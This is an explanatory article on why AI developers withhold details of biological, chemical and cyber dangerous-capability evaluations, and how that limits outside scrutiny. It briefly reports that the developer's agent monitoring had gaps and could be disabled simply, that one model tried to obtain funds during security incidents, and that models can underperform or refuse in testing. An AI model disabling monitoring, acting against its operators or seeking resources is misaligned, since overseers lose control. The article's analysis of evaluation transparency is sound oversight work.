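# Secrecy in dangerous-capability evaluations and its effects on outside scrutiny and entry to the field

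## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why their details are withheld

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI developers run most of these tests, usually before they release a model, and specialist companies, nonprofits and government institutes run others. The developer then describes the tests and results in a model report, which companies call a system card or model card. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes a periodic risk report that presents its case for how large the catastrophic risk from all its models is. Developers leave details out of both kinds of document, so outsiders have to check the conclusions using only what is published.

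### What developers test for

Testing starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause a given harm, how, and where AI would help them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models for biology and chemistry. In the first, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses the AI model to make and release a known weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses it in place of one of the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as capable of helping the science graduate, but judges that it cannot yet replace the specialist.

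In cybersecurity, testers check whether a model can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model at its "Critical" level, meaning the model can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Autonomy tests address the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might act against its operators' wishes and hide it, and the separate risk that a model might speed up research so much that it upsets international security. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is either a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. As a sign of acceleration, it looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace that it can attribute to AI.

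### How the tests work

The simplest format is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built a virology benchmark that includes images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it. Experts averaged 0.221, which serves as the human baseline for interpreting the model's score. Developers can easily repeat a benchmark on each new model, but answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

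In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. Anthropic's panel worked through catastrophic scenarios with an early version of Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert has). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the ratings and the scale but not the scenarios, so readers can't tell what the chemists disagreed about.

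An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Anthropic counts it among its high-effort methods and may skip it for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. A related exercise by the Frontier Design Group had no group working without AI. It gave five teams an AI model and 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a fictional engineered disease, and compared plant-disease specialists with general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

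In a long agent task, the model works alone for hours toward a goal, using tools. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied one in which the model receives a small set of measured RNA sequences, predicts the values of others and designs new ones. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, and according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them.

All four formats depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries or extra training. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it eight graded attempts by an earlier model and 24 hours of tool use instead of two. A model that refuses to answer looks weaker than it is, so Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on a version without the usual safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Readers can conclude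 little from a low score if they don't know how hard the testers tried to raise it.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. It also used external evaluators, people or organizations outside the developer who test its models or review its safety claims. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do autonomously.

### How results affect a release

Developers write thresholds into their own policies and tie safeguards to them. Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model could help with weapons at a level its policy treats as serious, so it released the model under stronger safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic released one model both as Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with those safeguards lifted.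 OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even inside the company, including encryption of the stored model and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a job.

Developers use more than test scores to make these decisions. Anthropic calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and it also relies on the red-teamers' reports. The decision to release a model can therefore depend on the kind of evidence that developers are least willing to publish.

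### Reasons for withholding detail

A developer can keep test materials entirely private, or it can redact a document by removing specific passages before publishing it. Seven reasons for withholding details come up. The examples in the table are deliberately trivial.

| Reason | Harmless example | Whom silence mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | A neighbour mentions where a family hides its spare key | The public |
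| Attention hazard | A museum director says that one gallery worries her, without saying why, and thieves start to look there | The public |
| Contamination | A teacher posts next week's exam online | The test, and everyone who relies on its scores |
| Unpatched weakness | A lock maker announces a faulty batch before customers can change their locks | The public, and the maker |
| Trade secret | A baker prints the recipe that rivals want | The developer |
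| Security law | An official knows from a secret source that a rumour is false and may not say so | The state, and through it the public |
| Reputation or legal exposure | A restaurant owner does not mention last month's failed inspection | The developer |

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard: a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. In an evaluation, the information most likely to pose this risk is in the questions, the reference answers used for marking and the transcripts of what the AI wrote. Talking about a danger can also attract malicious people, even without any technical detail, which is known as an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the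 Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that the weapons must be useful and began its own programme. They also recount that American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one. For the same reason, a developer may hesitate even to name the threat it tested for.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination, in which questions leak into training data and later models can score well from memory. Anthropic says it trusts the scores because Dyno has never published its sequences. This reason for secrecy applies even to tests of harmless skills, and it no longer holds once the developer retires the questions.

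A developer may withhold details of unpatched flaws in its own defences. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring of AI agents had gaps and could be disabled in simple ways. It gave the specifics only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, from which a later model might learn them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security practitioner, describes this as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

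Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, security law leaves the holder of the information no choice. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of American practice, describes a case from the 1960 presidential election. The challenger claimed that the United States lagged behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and the governing party's candidate could not rebut him because the contrary evidence came from secret overflights.

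Legal exposure is harder to document as a reason for secrecy, since companies rarely cite it. After three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, a US representative's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The questions included which models and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, what prompts the models had received, and how one model had tried to obtain funds. A company in that position has an interest in saying little. Anthropic may also have had better reasons, since prompts can reveal the content of a test that is still in use.

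### Why outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies

The last column of the table is easier to fill in for a general category than for a particular redaction. A single sentence in Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gives both motives: the company removed text either because it would directly increase the risk of misuse or because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Only someone who has seen the missing text can judge which applied. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including the title. Its September model report mentions internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research, many of which it had cut from the public risk report as "sensitive", which could equally mean a trade secret or a security concern. Some redactions serve both purposes. Instructions for switching off a company's monitoring,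 for example, would both help an attacker and embarrass the company.

Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing failures, so we can't assume that avoiding embarrassment usually determines what they withhold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its biological safeguards had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and that the same setting had switched off the logs. The company also redacted one incident in full from that report. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the draft objected that the company could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic published the objection but still withheld the incident.

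Outside reviewers can reduce doubts about what was withheld. METR saw all the text that Anthropic cut from the 2025 pilot and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the February report with five passages that the public version lacks. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic to some degree. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured by the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

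People outside AI companies also have mixed motives for secrecy. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that people concerned with catastrophic risk shut down too many conversations about biology by invoking information hazards. Gregory Lewis replied that the main reason for discretion was often instead that many biosecurity topics are politically delicate. A clumsy public remark, he wrote, can alienate the officials and scientists whose support a proposal needs.

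### The case for secrecy

Lewis and colleagues argue that how hazardous a piece of information is depends on who receives it. Even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of practical use only to something like a state, while one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. Publicising easily discovered facts adds little risk when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, since they know them already or soon will. When the adversaries are many and unsophisticated, it is risky to publicise even a fact that any expert could work out, because many of them would never work it out themselves. Anthropic's science graduate belongs to this second group, so "experts already know this" is a weak objection to a redaction in biology.

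Pieces of information that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Many harms require several pieces of knowledge, and Lewis and colleagues reason that each piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and that the hardest piece matters most. A red-teaming report or an uplift study shows where people get stuck and where the model helps them continue, so a full account can serve as a guide to the hardest steps even if no single sentence in it is dangerous.

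Information can also become more hazardous after it is published. Crawford and colleagues cite the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before anyone could print DNA cheaply. A developer can publish withheld details later, but it cannot make them secret again once they are public. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, quotes the argument that this asymmetry calls for extra caution whenever it is unclear how hazardous the information is.

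Lewis and colleagues still support disclosure, in whatever form most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They consider information that clarifies the size of a hazard very valuable, and evaluation results reasonably fit that description. They favour options between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who is reading. Two such options recur in AI. Tiered disclosure sorts information by hazard and gives each class to a different audience, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed for evaluation details. Structured access lets outsiders study a model or documents under technical and legal limits, without giving them copies.

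A further argument concerns who should decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* people who can each take some step, such as publishing a finding, and who each act if they believe it would do more good than harm. Call the true value of publishing *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution *F*. If *V*\* is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks it positive is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the chance that at least one of them does is

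*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

With *V*\* at −1 and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a lone judge publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. With four judges, at least one does so about half the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic judge decides for everyone. The paper's historical example is the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy from public scrutiny. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the scientists who rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox were another instance of the same problem.

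The remedy is for each person to require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting as the number of people who could act grows. In a version of the model where the value of acting is uncertain, the best rule for two people is to act only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four people, only on an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also show that the opposite problem arises when any one person can block a step. If each reviewer of a model report can insist on a cut, the most anxious reviewer decides what is removed, and too little is published. The argument therefore supports joint judgement, and it supports secrecy only where a single holder of the information can publish it alone.

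### The costs of secrecy

Advocates of caution concede that secrecy also does harm. Lewis and colleagues note that it can hamper the response to an emergency and leave well-meaning people to run into hazards they were not warned about. Crawford and colleagues add that outsiders cannot object to risky work they have never heard of, that visible attempts to suppress information can spread it, and that a field that never discusses its problems openly looks empty to newcomers. One argument collected by Nonlinear is that secret projects lose their outside critics and grow tolerant of waste and corruption because their managers no longer have to justify decisions. Secrecy can also protect an error. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. According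 to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a remedy. When other laboratories did receive samples, their results contradicted the original claims, and an existing antitoxin worked.

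## Biological and chemical tests: what published reports leave out

Developers' reports on biological and chemical tests omit some details that could help someone build a weapon and others that would not. In 2025, several outside researchers reviewed the published results and tried to work out how much of the missing material was of each kind.

### A checklist for model reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria, in six categories, for what a model report should contain when it describes a biology or chemistry benchmark. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Most of its eight authors work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They revised their draft after hearing from 23 experts in government, academia, nonprofits and AI companies.

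| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind each test; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format; who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; which safeguards were on; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average scores; the number of runs; the margin of error |
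| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human baseline |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. For the sample question criterion, a developer gets half a point for printing one question with an answer, and the full point for also saying whether that question is typical of the test. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a report describes either human graders or an AI grader.

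McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say what a score would prove, preferably before they run the test. In their sample text, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, since picking from a list is easier than working at a bench. If the model scores higher, the developer has to test further to find out whether it has the skill.

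The standard covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or uplift studies. A developer gets credit only for what is in the model report, even if the missing figure appears in the benchmark's paper. The standard also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a useless test.

To keep hazardous material off the list, the paper removes or adapts criteria that experts flagged as sensitive. A developer can also withhold a detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for it in the model report. In the paper's sample question, black bars cover the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the model had to write a long, multi-part protocol and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. A developer therefore can't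 easily blame a low grade on information hazards alone.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly for being among the most detailed reports available, so the results probably overstate how much the industry discloses. However, all three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it.

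Two of the three researchers graded every criterion separately for most tests and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first reading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. They sent the grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. The researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. All three had also helped write the standard they were applying.

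They then took the best grade that any test in any report had earned on each criterion. On this composite measure, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. (Each set of alternatives counts once in the total.) No single report came close to that result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

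Caution explains little of this variation. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for its scores but no human baseline, and the other two did the opposite. Since at least one company was willing to publish each of these details, neither is probably hazardous. Reed and colleagues think a developer could fix many of the gaps by copying a number from the benchmark's original paper.

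All three reports failed to meet seven criteria, including providing sample questions, fully describing elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that hazard, contamination and commercial value may explain the missing questions and elicitation details. Companies may also avoid committing to a result that would change their conclusion because they weigh the evidence as a whole and don't want a rigid rule.

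That last reason has nothing to do with hazard, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from a sentence stating which results would have raised a model's risk rating. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results that the company can revise later. OpenAI already set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how it would combine them into a verdict.

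### Gemini's missing human scores

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests. The new model did somewhat better on each, but without human scores, readers could not tell whether it was close to a competent biologist or far beyond one. Reed and colleagues found human expert scores for the same tests in published papers and added them to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

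Those scores were already public, so leaving them out hid nothing from attackers, but it made the results look less alarming than they were. The added comparison with experts is also flawed, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

### One virology test in two formats

The harder version comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the benchmark on which Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.58. Its questions are about troubleshooting complex virology experiments, and SecureBio wrote them to depend on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. The model either picks the single correct answer or, in the format SecureBio recommends, picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five options, a guesser has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the single right answer but only a 1 in 31 chance of finding the right combination.

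When SecureBio tested both models on virology troubleshooting in the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and the older o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's published table doesn't show this improvement. OpenAI used the single-answer format for o3 and reported 59%, the same score as o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that this easier format may have hit its ceiling, leaving no room for the better model to score higher.

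OpenAI disclosed the format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI did not warn readers about how the format could affect the result, as it did for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder.

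### Anthropic's 33 private questions

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private benchmark called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which the consultancy Deloitte supplied. Anthropic disclosed that the benchmark has 33 questions and covers biological weapons and specific steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether a vague summary would count as a correct answer. A high score could mean that the model knows what is in a textbook or that it can guide someone through a difficult step.

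Secrecy is much easier to justify here than for Gemini's human baselines, because the questions are about weapons and would lose their value if they leaked. But publishing a single redacted question would supply most of the missing information with little risk of contamination. OpenAI published redacted questions of this kind in 2024. The small number of questions is a separate problem. If a model gets half of 33 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so readers also need to know how Anthropic accounted for chance.

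### An uplift threshold that may be impossible to reach

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information on whether they tested for biological risk. Of the other four, Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta described less.

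Ho and Berg found that public benchmarks came with clear methods and sample questions, but models had already outscored the human experts on nearly all of them, so a high score was no longer very informative. They thought the VCT was the main exception. Harder private tests might be better evidence of real risk, but the companies described them in so little detail that Ho and Berg mostly had to take the results on trust. Because companies rarely run each other's private tests, it was also hard to say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on the study that worried Anthropic about Opus 4.

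In one uplift study, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model. Anthropic defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Anthropic did not report the range of possible scores. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could ever reach the threshold, but if they can, the threshold may be sensible.

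A second figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unclear. Ho and Berg guessed that Anthropic had calculated it as (*a* − *c*)/*a*, where *a* is the score with AI and *c* is the score without it. The guess fits, because a fivefold improvement means *a* = 5*c*, which gives 4*c*/5*c* = 0.8. Ho and Berg thought the plain difference, *a* − *c*, would be more natural. Reports should state the formula behind a safety threshold so that readers don't have to guess it.

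Ho and Berg accept that Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the grading rubric, since it could reveal which dangerous steps the model handles well. The range of the scale would not reveal this. They also think it would usually not be hazardous to say what kind of elicitation a company used or who did its red-teaming. They note that OpenAI did not say in its report on o3 and o4-mini whether its biology red-teamers were experts. They conclude that information hazards are unlikely to fully explain the omissions, and that companies also have an incentive to under-report or under-test dangerous abilities to avoid extra safety work.

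None of the other companies had published clear thresholds for individual tests, so Anthropic was open to criticism partly because it had published one. Ho and Berg agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons object to such tests for other reasons, mainly to do with laboratory skills and equipment, but Ho and Berg thought the evidence was too weak to rule out the danger.

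### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

A company can describe its tests well without explaining how it got from the scores to its conclusion. This is the main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). OpenAI's o3 did so well on one of the company's four biology tests that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, the threshold for its High category, and did not explain why o3 fell short.

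The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently or completely with the key bottlenecks. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was below its level of concern. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was the less capable of the two, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

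Anthropic said it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because its models' scores were rising. Stein-Perlman found this kind of reasoning missing elsewhere. Anthropic's explanation does not cover Sonnet 4.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a caveat. In its report on the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its tests from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, were saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said that the new models were below the threshold on these tests but did not repeat the caveat.

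Weak elicitation makes all of this harder to judge, because it lowers scores without any visible sign. Stein-Perlman gives examples from outside biology and acknowledges that they are cherry-picked, since too little information is public for a systematic study. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models on some AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind changed its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Meta used a low score on a set of hacking tests to rule out danger, but other researchers then raised the score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Meta's test had therefore not ruled out danger, although the model turned out not to be dangerous.

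### Reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 partly supports this. For the RNA-design task, Anthropic disclosed that the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (short chunks of text), and that human participants had two to three hours. It used the participants' 75th percentile and best individual result as benchmarks. With these figures, an outsider can at least argue that the model had too little time.

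Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated its version of the VCT to suit newer models, and it published old and new scores for two of them. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and the reversal shows readers how little weight to put on a gap of three or four points. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar change in a dated note to its GPT-6 Astra report, which added results on newer versions of some alignment tests.

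Other gaps from 2025 remain. Anthropic printed no sample biology questions for Mythos 5.1, and it referred readers to earlier model reports for detailed descriptions of three tests, including the VCT. Under STREAM's rules, details in an earlier report earn no credit. Anthropic also called the VCT multiple-choice without saying whether the model had to choose one answer or all the correct ones, the distinction that had hidden o3's progress. It now covers biological and chemical threat models, capabilities and safeguards in its risk reports as well, so the evidence is spread over more kinds of document than before.

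Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio evaluation that tests whether models can design DNA that gets past the safety screening at gene-synthesis companies. It said the automatic grader might reject designs that would work and accept ones that would not. Readers can assess this reason, which they could not do when the caveat disappeared in 2025.

The reasoning behind the verdict is clearer too. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower benchmark on both automated tests for help with new weapons, but Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist. The company listed the weaknesses behind this conclusion, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and occasional misrepresentation of published findings. It also acknowledged that the version used in red-teaming may have shown these weaknesses more strongly than the released model, and said this modestly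 lowered its confidence in the conclusion.

Anthropic did not say what would have changed its conclusion. It noted that no expert had yet given any of its models the top red-teaming rating, but it did not say whether one such rating would be enough or how many experts would have to agree.

What published reports leave out matters more now that the dispute is over a higher threshold. In 2025, OpenAI was defending its view that o3 fell just short of the company's High capability threshold. Notebookcheck reported that GPT-6 Astra is rated High for biology and chemistry, and the remaining question is how far it is from Critical. Anthropic also treats its strongest models as past its lower threshold. Its evidence on the higher threshold comes largely from red-teaming by a small number of experts, and the first version of the STREAM reporting standard does not cover red-teaming.

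Practice elsewhere in the industry varies in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with twelve open models and gives the output limit (65,536 tokens per call), the reasoning setting (the highest available) and the number of runs (three per benchmark). It also explains a correction for stray dollar signs that would have caused right answers to be marked wrong. The report shows that the testing was light, because the model answered each knowledge question in a single turn, without tools. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence about what a determined user could get from the model over several days.

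The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts Meta's biology and chemistry tests into three categories, one of them public. It also reports that scores varied with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. This disclosure is useful because readers rarely learn how much a score depends on such choices.

Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) includes the VCT and compares the model with two earlier Nova models. Amazon also describes how experts built an image test around 105 chemicals, some dangerous, some safe and some contested. The test treats refusal as the right response to a dangerous question, so the score combines the model's knowledge with the effectiveness of its safeguards. Readers assessing the risk from users who bypass the safeguards would want separate results for each.

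Government bodies have begun to write their own reporting guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state each test's purpose and document their metrics, data and procedures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets in July 2026, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026).

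An outside evaluator can also publish what a developer leaves out. SecureBio has tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published its own reports on some of them. Its rules require it to disclose the tests, tools and settings it used and the model versions it could access. It withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by consulting outside experts or a reference set of biology prompts that models should refuse. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority to cut unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it must say whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

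## Cyber tests: claims that rest on undisclosed vulnerabilities

Once a program's maintainers have fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, whoever found the flaw can publish the details at little risk. A published recipe for a biological weapon can't be fixed this way, so an AI developer may have to keep that kind of detail private indefinitely. Secrecy about software flaws is usually temporary, and outsiders can hold a developer to publishing the details when it ends. Until then, if a developer announces a dangerous new hacking ability, outsiders have to take its word that the flaws exist.

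### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually handle new flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately and give them a fixed time to make repairs before publishing anything. Anthropic follows this procedure for flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

1. An outside security firm reproduces the suspected flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic has hired six such firms. It sends other findings straight to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because they have asked for everything.
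2. The maintainers get the report privately and have 90 days to act.
3. The maintainers write and release a fix, called a patch. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Anthropic can add 14 days if they are making progress and reserves the right to change the deadline in extenuating circumstances.
4. Anthropic publishes the details. The flaw often also gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known flaws.

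Publishing details of a flaw can still hurt people who have not installed the patch, so finders often wait a little after the patch is released. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to publish details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw. Flaws it has found but not reported therefore have no deadline. Anthropic says it has confirmed many such flaws but lacks the capacity to report them all.

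### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company first wanted safeguards on the model's most dangerous abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

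Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had written exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The oldest flaw described in the paper was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers had already patched it.

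Carlini and colleagues could say little about the rest because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Their post left out the technical details and the names of the affected projects, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Anthropic had good reason to test Mythos Preview on previously unknown flaws, because the model had nearly maxed out the company's existing benchmarks and contamination can't inflate results on flaws that nobody had found before. But the evidence stays secret until the flaws are patched.

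The claim that the model had found thousands more serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors checked 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

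Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. Nine days after the announcement, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that VulnCheck could tie only one catalogued flaw to Glasswing. That was weak evidence against Anthropic, because very few flaws should have been public by then under a 90-day deadline.

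### What outsiders could establish without the secret flaws

Some of Anthropic's evidence did not depend on undisclosed flaws. In one experiment, it gave two models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them patched in the next version. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. An outsider with access to both models could repeat this comparison without putting Firefox users at much risk. The experiment also tests the ability that most worried Anthropic in internal testing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, more than its skill at finding them.

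The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI called the model a step up in a field already moving fast. But the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

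In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find. One sceptical argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview's improvement at writing exploits was real and large. It put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well past GPT-5.5.

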